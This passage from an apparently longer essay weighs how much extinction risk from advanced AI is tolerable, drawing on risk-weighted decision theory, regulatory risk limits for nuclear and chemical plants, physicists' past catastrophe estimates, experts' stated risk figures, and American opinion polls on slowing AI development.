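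Sheila avoids the gamble even though her hundredth bird is worth as much to her as her first, so her caution doesn't come from the curvature of her utility. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, notes that the theory can also explain the choices Allais described. Suppose $5 million is worth twice as much to someone as $1 million, and she squares probabilities. If $1 million is worth 1, then in the first pair the certain $1 million is worth 1 and the gamble 0.99, so she takes the certain million. In the second pair, the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.02 and the 11% chance of $1 million only 0.012, so she switches to the bigger prize.

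Suppose extinction has a utility of 0, the status quo 1 and successful deployment of AI 2. If deployment succeeds with probability p and otherwise causes extinction, it has higher expected utility than the status quo when 2p > 1, which means the risk of extinction must be below 50%. Squaring p to represent aversion to risk changes the condition to 2p² > 1, so the probability of success must exceed about 71% and the risk of extinction must be below about 29%.

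The same change applied to the cutoffs from earlier models gives these results:

| Benefit of success | Ordinary cutoff | Cutoff with squared probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, γ = 2 | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 10% growth and halved mortality, γ = 2 | 29% | 16% |
| 1,400 years of life, 3% discounting | 44% | 25% |
| 1,400 years of life, no discounting | 97% | 83% |

Aversion to risk roughly halves the smaller cutoffs but lowers the largest one much less. It isn't obvious how cautious people may reasonably be. Squaring gives the worse half of a set of outcomes three times the weight of the better half. According to Mogensen, Buchak considers a ratio of five to one close to the limit of what is reasonable. With that ratio, the cutoff for an AI that doubles value would be about 24%.

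### When extinction isn't the worst outcome

Caution lowers these cutoffs because extinction is the worst outcome in the models. Pettigrew considers what happens if a long and miserable future is worse than extinction. His argument concerns longtermists, who consider protecting and improving humanity's distant future among the most urgent priorities.

In Pettigrew's example, humanity has a one-in-100,000 chance of a billion years of great happiness and a one-in-ten-million chance of a billion years of equally great misery. Expected utility gives the happy future a hundred times the weight of the miserable one, so preventing extinction is worthwhile. Pettigrew then raises probabilities to the power of 1.5, which is less cautious than squaring them. The happy future's weight falls to about 3 in 100 million, while the miserable future's rises to about 15 in 100 million, nearly five times as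 much. A risk-averse longtermist should therefore prefer a higher chance of a peaceful extinction to a higher chance of survival.

Pettigrew doesn't recommend this. He says many people will take it as proof that something is wrong with the longtermist's ethical assumptions, and he stays neutral on what to conclude. But the example shows that aversion to risk doesn't always favour caution about AI. Suppose going without AI carries a 10% chance of a tyranny worth −1, and a successful AI would prevent it. With the earlier values and squared probabilities, the cutoff rises from 29% to 44%. If AI instead created the risk of tyranny, the cutoff would fall.

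Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that working directly against permanent tyranny, war and factory farming is a better way to avoid a miserable future than hastening extinction. If two policies reduce the chance of misery equally, even the most cautious person should prefer the one that leads to a better future over the one that leads to extinction. The two authors also doubt that extinction could be peaceful. Most people want to have children, so anyone trying to bring it about would probably need violence, which could make a miserable future more likely.

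This reply is convincing about Pettigrew's charity for ending humanity, but it doesn't remove the broader difficulty for AI. The people deciding whether to deploy a system may not have a separate way to prevent tyranny. They have to judge whether the system makes tyranny more or less likely.

Philosophers also disagree about whose caution should count. Buchak argues that people who choose for someone else, without knowing that person's attitude to risk, should assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable, and she extends this to decisions that mainly affect future generations. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh object that decisions made today can change who is born and how cautious they are. One policy might produce a cautious population that wishes its ancestors had chosen the other policy, while the other would have produced a bold population that wishes they had chosen the first.

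Mogensen finds a related problem. He thinks respecting people's attitudes to risk means assessing each person's prospects by her own standards and then combining the results. But someone who will exist only if humanity survives has no prospects to assess in the outcomes where she never exists, so we can't use the principle to decide how cautious to be on behalf of possible future people. Neither objection applies to the eight billion people who already exist, so anyone who wants to respect attitudes to risk still has a reason to be cautious for their sake.

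### Taking the gamble for everyone

The patient in Bostrom's surgery comparison would normally decide for herself whether to have the operation. But nobody has asked most people whether they want to take a chance on superintelligence, and a person who refuses can't opt out. Haggstrom compares the leaders of AI companies with a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, though the driver in his story asks the passengers first.

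Requiring everyone to agree would be too strong. Haggstrom acknowledges that it would give each person a veto and stop almost any large project, including many that have made the world richer. He instead wants democratic consent, which would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In 2025 he thought neither condition was met. He later criticised Bostrom's 2026 paper for not mentioning consent.

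When a reader raised a similar objection, Bostrom replied that someone can analyse the risks of an operation to inform the patient's choice without taking that choice away. Analysing the risks of AI could likewise help whoever decides. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also means that even a very favourable result wouldn't give a company permission to act on it.

Supporters of an early launch can answer that not deploying AI imposes deaths too, since superintelligence might save many of the 62 million people who die each year. A ban would prevent an 80-year-old from taking a gamble she wanted, and she may not have consented to the ban either. Someone who judges policies only by their results has no reason to treat deaths from not deploying AI as less important than deaths caused by AI.

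But most people distinguish between killing someone and failing to save her. A company that declines to build superintelligence doesn't kill a person who dies of old age, whereas a company that builds it might kill a healthy child who would otherwise have lived for decades. The distinction is less clear for a government ban, because the government would be stopping others from developing something that could save lives. Governments already do this when they keep untested drugs from dying patients, even though a patient who takes such a drug usually risks only her own life.

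A vote would treat both kinds of imposed death more fairly than leaving the choice to a company, though it could still force a minority to accept the gamble or go without its benefits. Voters could not correct a decision to launch an AI that killed everyone. They could correct a mistaken refusal by launching the AI later, although people who had died in the meantime would have lost their chance to benefit.

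## Risk limits set for other technologies and proposed for AI

For decades, regulators have decided how much risk to accept when licensing reactors and chemical plants, and some have set numerical limits. No country has voted on the larger question of how much catastrophic risk to accept from AI.

### What people have put up with

Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to infer acceptable risk from the risks people already faced. In a 1969 article in *Science*, he assumed that society had found a roughly optimal balance of risk and benefit by trial and error. He measured risk as deaths per hour of exposure. For activities people choose, such as skiing, he measured the benefit by how much participants spent on them. For risks people can't easily avoid, such as those from electric power, he used the activity's contribution to a person's income.

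Starr concluded that accepted risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people tolerate about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He based this partly on a comparison of accident rates and hourly wages in American mining. He also concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones with the same benefit.

The cube rule can't hold for benefits as large as those people expect from AI. Under the rule, a benefit 100 times as large would justify a million times the risk, so people who tolerated a one-in-a-million chance of death for the smaller benefit would have to accept certain death for the larger one. The rule is doubtful even for ordinary technologies, because Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's relationships and found them very sensitive to how one handles the data.

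Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues, in *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The members also said how much safer each one would have to become to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could be and still be acceptable.

Their answers contradicted Starr in two ways. They saw little relationship between the benefits of the 30 items and their current risks, and they thought most of those risks were too high. But they would accept higher risks for greater benefits, as Starr expected. They would also tolerate more risk if it was voluntary, familiar, well understood or under their own control, so Starr's factor of 1,000 may reflect several differences between skiing and power stations besides choice. Extinction risk from AI is largely involuntary,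 unfamiliar, poorly understood and outside people's control.

A small sample from one civic group can't show what the whole public would accept, but it casts doubt on Starr's main assumption. People may run a risk because they don't know about it, because the alternatives are worse or because someone else decided for them. Asbestos workers kept working with the material for decades while some manufacturers hid what they knew about the dangers, so their behaviour didn't show that the risk was acceptable, even to them.

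Starr's method has a further problem with extinction because it relies on accident records, which cannot include an accident that killed everyone. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that anyone could identify a "socially acceptable" threshold even for ordinary hazards.

### Regulators' numbers

Britain's Health and Safety Executive published its limits on the yearly risk of death in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It considers a risk above one in 1,000 intolerable for workers in most circumstances. The limit is one in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk for the wider good of society. It regards a risk below about one in a million as broadly acceptable.

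Between the upper limit and the broadly acceptable level, operators must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The operator of a plant that imposes a yearly risk of one in 20,000 on its neighbours is within the limit but could still break the law by failing to fit a cheap safety valve.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals for reactors in 1986. A reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of accidental death, an increase of about one in two million a year, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer, an increase of about one in 500,000 a year. The commission also wanted nuclear power to be at least about as safe as other practical ways of generating electricity.

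It also uses a guideline of one in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core. The guideline applies to each reactor, so if the world's roughly 440 reactors all just met it, one would suffer core damage about every 23 years. The guideline can be much looser than the limits on deaths because a meltdown may kill nobody outside the plant. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half the core melted, and the containment building held in nearly all the radioactive material.

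### When one accident can kill many people

Some regulators set stricter limits for accidents that could kill many people at once. Under a Dutch guideline for hazardous plants, an accident that kills at least ten people should happen no more than once in 100,000 years. The permitted frequency falls a hundredfold with each tenfold rise in the death toll, to once in ten million years for 100 deaths and once in a billion years for 1,000.

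The argument for giving extra weight to deaths in disasters is that a disaster can also destroy a community and overwhelm its hospitals. The objection is that a life is worth the same however many other people die at the same time. A government that spends ten times as much per life to prevent disasters as it does to prevent single deaths will save fewer people overall than it could with the same money. This objection is weakest for extinction, at least for anyone who cares about future generations, because extinction would also prevent those generations from existing.

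Without such a rule, the British limit on an individual's risk of death, one in 10,000 a year, would allow the same yearly chance of human extinction from AI. This assumes that AI could kill people only by killing everyone, so that each person's risk of dying from it equals the risk of extinction. With eight billion people, a one-in-10,000 chance is an expected 800,000 deaths a year. Over a decade, the risk adds up to about 0.1%, or eight million expected deaths. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses the same arithmetic to argue that cutting the risk by 0.1% is well worth doing.

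If a plant exposes 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, the expected toll is one death every ten years. If all 8 billion people in the world faced the same risk, the expected toll would be about 800,000 deaths a year, which no regulator who allows the plant to operate means to permit. Limits on individual risk work tolerably well because few people are usually exposed, but they fail when everyone is exposed.

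The table shows how much extinction risk different rules would allow. Under the British rule for large accidents, an accident that kills 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years at a single site. For an accident that kills exactly 50, that is 0.01 expected deaths a year. The third row applies the same expected toll to an accident that kills eight billion people, and the fourth extends the Dutch guideline.

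| Rule | Yearly extinction risk allowed | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| British limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| British 50-death rule, scaled up | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 |
| Dutch guideline, scaled up | 1 in 64 billion trillion | Practically none |

Nobody wrote these rules for extinction risks, and the last two rows extrapolate them absurdly far. The strictest and loosest results differ by a factor of more than a billion billion, so the standards we apply to other industries don't settle what the limit for AI should be.

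### Physicists and the end of the world

Physicists have twice had to consider whether an experiment could destroy the world. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some Manhattan Project scientists worried that the explosion might set off a runaway fusion reaction in the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, discussed this with the writer Pearl Buck in 1959. According to her article, he would have stopped the project if the chance of such a reaction had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower.

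News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a copy of a *Guardian* report, gives Compton's figure as one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists, later maintained that the reaction was impossible. If Buck reported Compton correctly, Compton was one of the few people to set a numerical limit on extinction risk and have the power to enforce it. With the population of 1945, the limit Buck reported allowed about 7,000 expected deaths.

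The second debate began in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to collide heavy atomic nuclei. Critics asked whether the machine might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert the whole Earth into matter like itself. Physicists answered that theory made this extremely implausible, and that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz used astronomical evidence to put the chance of catastrophe below one in 50 million.

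In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), the physicist Adrian Kent argued that this limit was much less reassuring than it sounded. With six billion people alive, a one-in-50-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths, and no laboratory would get permission for an experiment expected to kill 120 people. Kent calculated that the risk would have to be below about one in a million billion a year to match existing policy on radiation, even if future generations were ignored.

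Kent's criticism applies to the astronomical limit. The true risk could have been far lower or zero, so his criticism doesn't show that the machine was dangerous. But he was right that people who call one in 50 million negligible are probably thinking of their own chance of dying and forgetting to multiply it by the number of people at risk.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that calculating a tiny risk is not enough, because the calculation may be wrong. For example, physicists might estimate a risk at one in a billion, with a one-in-10,000 chance that their argument has a serious flaw. If the risk would be one in 1,000 given such a flaw, the possibility of a flaw alone contributes a risk of one in ten million, 100 times the original estimate.

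The physicists had a well-tested theory and billions of years of natural collisions to check it against. AI developers have neither, so they would find it much harder to show that a risk was below even one in 10,000.

### Aaronson's Faust parameter

In a February 2023 blog post, *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, where answers exist. He wrote that his own might be as high as 2%.

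Aaronson was thinking of gains in knowledge, such as a quantum theory of gravity or an explanation of consciousness, and didn't consider wealth or long life. By the cutoff formula, someone who would accept at most a 2% risk values a future with those answers about 2% more than one without them. A 2% risk of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, far more than the collider physicists considered for a smaller set of answers. Aaronson stated 2% as a personal preference and didn't propose it as a rule for anyone else.

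He also gave an argument against very strict limits. He said campaigners in the 1970s and 1980s ignored the danger of going without nuclear power. They made it so expensive that the world burned more fossil fuel, which he thought did more harm than the reactors would have done. The comparison is fair for risks that a country can survive. It is weaker for extinction, which cannot be reversed, whereas people can still do something about a warming climate.

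### Russell's and Tegmark's stricter standards

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asks for proof that companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in 100 million, in a statement quoted in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). This limit is about a million times stricter than Aaronson's number, though the two aren't directly comparable because Aaronson's is a one-time risk and Russell's recurs every year. Over a century, Russell's limit would allow a total risk of one in a million.

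In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell argues that if people accept a yearly chance of one in ten million of a nuclear meltdown, they should accept a chance of extinction no higher than one in 100 million to one in a billion. He concludes that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. That multiple corresponds to a yearly extinction risk of about one in 1,000. If the risk were 10% over a decade, or about 1% a year, the multiple would be one million to ten million.

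Russell's comparison with nuclear reactors isn't consistent across sources. Cumming's press release gives the reactor standard as one in 100 million. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, uses a meltdown risk of one in a million when reporting Russell's argument, and likens Russell's limit for AI to the risk from an asteroid. The American guideline for core damage is one in 10,000, which is looser than all of these.

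Russell's step from a limit for meltdowns to one for extinction is also a guess. He makes the limit ten to 100 times stricter, but extinction would kill far more than 100 times as many people as any meltdown has. International agencies have estimated that Chernobyl may eventually cause about 4,000 deaths among the people most exposed to its radiation. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, two million times as many, so a limit tightened in proportion to deaths would be far below one in a billion.

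Russell's limit also does not depend on how much good the AI would do. In his statement to the US Senate, he said the economic value of human-level AI would be "enormous" if people handled it well. But he puts the burden on developers to prove that their systems are safe, however valuable they are. Someone who counts only people alive today could find this limit too strict. Running an AI at a yearly extinction risk of one in a million would cause an expected 8,000 deaths a year, far fewer than the number of people who die every day. If the AI would cure ageing, waiting even a month to reduce the risk to one in 100 million could lead to more deaths than it prevented.

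That objection matters little because developers are far from a risk of one in a million. Russell's main complaint is that company leaders admit to risks of 10% or more that they can neither justify nor reduce, and at that level his exact limit makes little difference. He has also asked governments to set acceptable levels "for each type of consequence", according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Separate levels would allow looser limits for lesser harms.

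Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also uses nuclear reactors to illustrate how a safety rule could work. In a debate published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he says a company must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can start building a reactor. That number matches the American guideline for core damage, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats as a goal and not a legal requirement. For AI, Tegmark wants companies to measure a system's harms and benefits and independent experts to decide whether it does more good than harm, as they do for new medicines.

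Tegmark tolerates little risk partly because he thinks most of the benefit is available without superintelligence. He expects controllable tools to discover drugs and prevent road deaths, and would rather get superintelligence safely in 20 years than race to build it in three. If he is right about the tools, superintelligence would add less benefit and so justify less risk. He and three of his students have also proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Regulators could compare that probability with a limit, but they would still have to decide what the limit should be.

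Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who opposed him in the debate, doubts that such a system would work. He points out that aviation regulators check specific things, such as the materials in a turbine blade, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. He says nobody yet knows what the equivalent checks for AI would be. He also fears that established businesses would use a powerful regulator to block useful AI that threatened them.

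Ball is right that a number is useless without a way to test it. But he accepts that lawsuits can't deal with the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic and nobody would be left to sue after extinction. When asked for his estimate of the probability of doom, he gave 0.01%, which he later said he had made up on the spot. Spread evenly over ten years, that risk would still be 1,000 times Russell's yearly limit.

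### Company and official thresholds

AI companies have mostly set limits on what their models can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, or on how the models score in tests. The risk framework that Elon Musk's company xAI published in August 2025 includes probabilities, aiming for a model to answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. Neither target limits the chance of a catastrophe, which also depends on who asks and what they can do with the answer.

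The European Union, in its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, asks companies to decide in advance which severe risks they would accept, but lets them set the levels. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung defend relying mainly on capability limits for now, because risk estimates are so unreliable. They still want companies to state how much risk they would tolerate and base the capability limits on that. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether a company that has met its own standard is accepting a risk of one in a million or one in ten.

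### What the builders estimate

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he believed there was a greater than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade, according to a BBC report cited in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) describes this as a personal estimate. In October, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, put the ten-year risk at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). The other figures below come from Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

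| Person | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | 1 in 3 | AI kills humanity within ten years |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10% to 25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Elon Musk, xAI | About 20% | "Doom" |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly Google | 10% to 20% | "Doom" |

Spread evenly over ten years, Hubinger's 10% is about 1% a year. That is 100 times the British limit for a member of the public and a million times Russell's limit. Turner's figure is about 4% a year.

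These numbers are subjective estimates. Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, told CNN that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". Some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control that leaves people alive. Some in the field describe the risk without giving a number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, considers doom a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

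A broader definition of catastrophe makes high risk estimates more likely. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a study in which experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The study counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina cost more than that, so a 10% chance of such a loss is much less serious than a 10% chance of extinction.

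Even a perfect estimate of the risk wouldn't show how much risk is tolerable. Many of Aaronson's readers confused the two, and some took his Faust parameter of 2%, the risk he would accept, as his estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson replied that he had never said so. He then put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in humanity's extinction at about 2% too. But he thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured continuing with extreme caution. If his estimate had risen to 20%, his Faust parameter could have stayed at 2%, and he would have had a strong reason to change his mind about continuing.

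Hubinger's figure likewise doesn't mean that he finds a 10% risk acceptable, and inferring that he does because he still works at Anthropic would repeat Starr's mistake. A researcher who thinks the risk is 12% without her work and 10% with it has a good reason to stay, even if she believes nobody should build the technology at a risk above one in a million.

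## What surveys show about wanting the benefits and accepting the risk

The decision models assume that people want to be rich and to live for centuries. Polls suggest that many Americans do, but few of them want the superintelligence that might make it possible, and most want AI companies to slow down.

### Whether people want abundance and long life

In 2025 an amateur pollster began paying a commercial service to ask Americans unusual questions. The service recruits people who answer online polls for small rewards and weights their answers to match the census. Roughly 200 to 500 people answered each question, so sampling error alone is about four to seven percentage points. Most of the people left out of the table were unsure.

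| Question, in short | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Would you live forever in perfect health and youth? | 66% | 14% |
| Should greatly extending healthy life be a top priority for humanity? | 35% | 35% |
| Would the world be better if everyone could work only as they liked and still live well, with robots doing the rest? | 51% | 25% |
| Would it be better if magic provided the same plenty and took nothing from anyone? | 38% | 34% |
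| Would it be good if everyone earned ten times as much after inflation? | 39% | 19% |
| Is building superintelligent AI a good idea? | 6% | 75% |

The question about living forever included "perfect health and youth" and the option to change one's mind at any time. Those who said no worried mainly about overpopulation and inequality, but a second version that ruled out both problems got almost the same answers. Either these weren't the real objections, or people didn't believe the problems would be avoided.

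Support is much lower when the wording is less generous. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they would want treatments that slowed ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Only 38% said yes, and 56% said no. An academic survey that guaranteed physical and mental health found support much closer to the 66%. People asked about living to 120 probably imagine being very frail, unless they are promised youth. This fits Bostrom's view that people are content with about seventy years mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness.

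People also seem keener on a long life for themselves than on longer lives as a public goal. Support was 66% when the question was about their own choice, but 35% when it was about humanity's priorities.

The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows a similar gap. The institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Of these, 83% said curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts. Only 58% said "ending disease, aging, and death" was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 22% said it was a bad one. Part of the drop must be because superhuman AI is more frightening. But 66% of the same people said abundance was a good reason to build superhuman AI, so the prospect of ending ageing seems to put some people off by itself.

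The answers about post-scarcity are harder to explain. The amateur pollster expected at least 80% support and got 51%. The pollster suspected that the robots in the question had reminded people of losing their jobs and replaced them with magic, but support fell to 38%. Some people may value work for its own sake, or expect idleness to make everyone miserable. Others may distrust any offer that sounds too good to be true, or assume that prices would rise even when told they wouldn't.

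I wouldn't take the answers of the 34% who opposed magical abundance literally, since few people turn down a pay rise. Taken literally, their answers would mean that they think abundance is bad, so for them it couldn't justify any risk of extinction.

Only 6% thought building superintelligence was a good idea, far fewer than wanted to live forever. When the pollster first asked, in mid-2025, 25% thought superhuman AI would ever be possible, and about six months later 35% did. So most people were judging something they didn't expect to exist, and they may not have connected it with long life.

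### What people expect from AI

Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reports on a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, conducted for Yahoo in October 2025. Sixty percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would help solve problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change, and 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity". These percentages add up to 113%, so at least 13% of people thought both were likely.

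These were probably not careful forecasts. In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for people to control. At least 24% must have thought both likely, although the two are hard to reconcile.

Americans are most hopeful about AI's effect on medicine. In a survey from early 2026 by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, but only 17% expected its overall effect on the country over the next ten years to be positive, while 42% expected it to be negative.

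Most Americans also doubt that everyone will share in the gains from AI. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* cites a Quinnipiac University finding that 64% don't expect AI to benefit everybody, while 8% think it very likely that it will. This doubt conflicts with one of the main premises of Jones's case for accepting some risk, that everyone gets the same growth.

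The share of people who say AI's benefits outweigh its harms depends a lot on whether the pollster offers a middle option. Gallup (2026) found that 39% think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, and 52% think it does equal amounts of both, which leaves at most 9% for more good than harm. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered no middle option, and found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has a fairly typical result with a middle option, in which 25% thought the benefits for society were greater, 36% thought the drawbacks were, 20% called them equal and 19% didn't know.

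*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI and that young adults' concern is rising. But a May 2026 poll described in YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) found that young people were more likely than older people both to expect economic gains that benefit everyone and to fear for jobs they depend on.

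### Slowing down, pausing or carrying on

In September 2026, several pollsters asked Americans what AI companies should do. The subject was in the news because a researcher had quit Anthropic, accusing it of gambling with people's lives, and Anthropic's chief executive had called on American AI companies to slow down together.

Public First, polling for Politico, came closest to asking people to weigh the benefits against the risk. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 48% of 2,064 adults thought AI was already "good enough" and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks. Another 31% wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits.

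In the same poll, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk and 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% of adults saw such a risk but didn't choose a pause. Some of them may have thought the benefits were worth the risk. Others may have doubted that a pause would work, worried about China or not known what to answer.

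When surveys offer a choice between stopping AI development and slowing it down, more people choose slowing down. Given four options by Quinnipiac, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same preference, along with optimism about what AI could do for science.

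Support for a ban on more powerful AI can depend heavily on the alternative offered. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulating AI. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban. When it was mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. The second result is the better guide to what people want, because most of those who preferred a ban to no regulation evidently preferred safety standards to a ban.

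People say they would give up some speed for safety. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Most voters also preferred caution when the reason given for speed was competition rather than abundance. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 poll in which eight in ten voters wanted careful development and two in ten preferred moving quickly to stay ahead of countries like China.

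The wish for a slower pace predates September's news. In YouGov's May poll, 71% already thought AI was developing too fast, and 2% thought too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that a late-September AP-NORC poll put the figures at 64% and 8%. The two pollsters use different panels, so the difference is weak evidence that opinion softened.

Many people want the benefits of superhuman AI but don't want companies to build it yet. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% thought developers should never build it, or should build it only after confirming it was safe and controllable. Since 66% called abundance a good reason to build it, at least 30% must have held both views. They were accepting a delay in the benefits rather than giving them up, and delay is also often the best choice in Bostrom's model.

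A survey cited in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI researchers a similar choice. The respondents were 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Seventy-seven percent gave priority to designing systems "with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. Hardly anyone would defend an unacceptable profile, so the 23% who chose direct pursuit may be the more interesting result. The question also left each member to decide what was acceptable.

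None of these questions specifies the probability of extinction or the size of the benefit, so a person who puts the risk at 0.1% and finds that too high gives the same answer as one who puts it at 50% and would tolerate 20%.

### Believing in extinction and voting on something else

Saying that AI could kill everyone doesn't seem to change what most people care about in politics. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine *The Argument*, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two, so only about one in 13 of those who expected extinction treated AI as a leading issue. Most of the voters who named AI didn't expect extinction.

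The headline's "don't care" is too strong. Voters could choose only two issues, and someone who can't pay the rent may put the cost of living first whatever she thinks about the next fifty years. She may also think no politician would do anything about AI. But if 27% of voters really believed that everyone they know would probably be killed, it's hard to see why so few would put AI near the top. Many of them probably meant something much weaker by "likely", or had never thought about the question until the pollster asked.

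Giving AI a low priority doesn't mean voters accept its risks, but it leaves governments freer to accept those risks for them, because voters are unlikely to punish anyone over an issue they don't rank highly. Jain thinks this could change quickly. He compares AI with abortion in the United States, where polls didn't show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. *The Argument* ran its poll in late May and early June 2026, before the warnings that made the news in September.

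### Whether optimists want less caution

If the prospect of abundance makes people tolerate more risk, those who expect more from AI should want less caution. Some of the evidence points that way. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, breaks down Politico's results by how people voted in 2024:

| | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 60% | 70% |
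| Continue, because of the benefits | 40% | 28% |
| Pause, to reduce the risks | 44% | 58% |

Trump voters were more willing to accept the argument based on AI's benefits, but they also saw somewhat less risk, and Trump has dismissed the danger and promoted AI as an economic priority. The table can't separate these explanations.

AI researchers expect much more from AI than the public does. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 of them in the summer of 2024, out of nearly 100,000 invited. Eighty-seven percent thought the benefits equalled or outweighed the risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. Only 9% of the researchers thought the risks were greater, against 28% of the public. But most researchers weren't thinking about extinction. When asked what one thing worried them most, only 3% named an existential risk, so their answers are weak evidence that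 people who expect large benefits also tolerate catastrophic risk.

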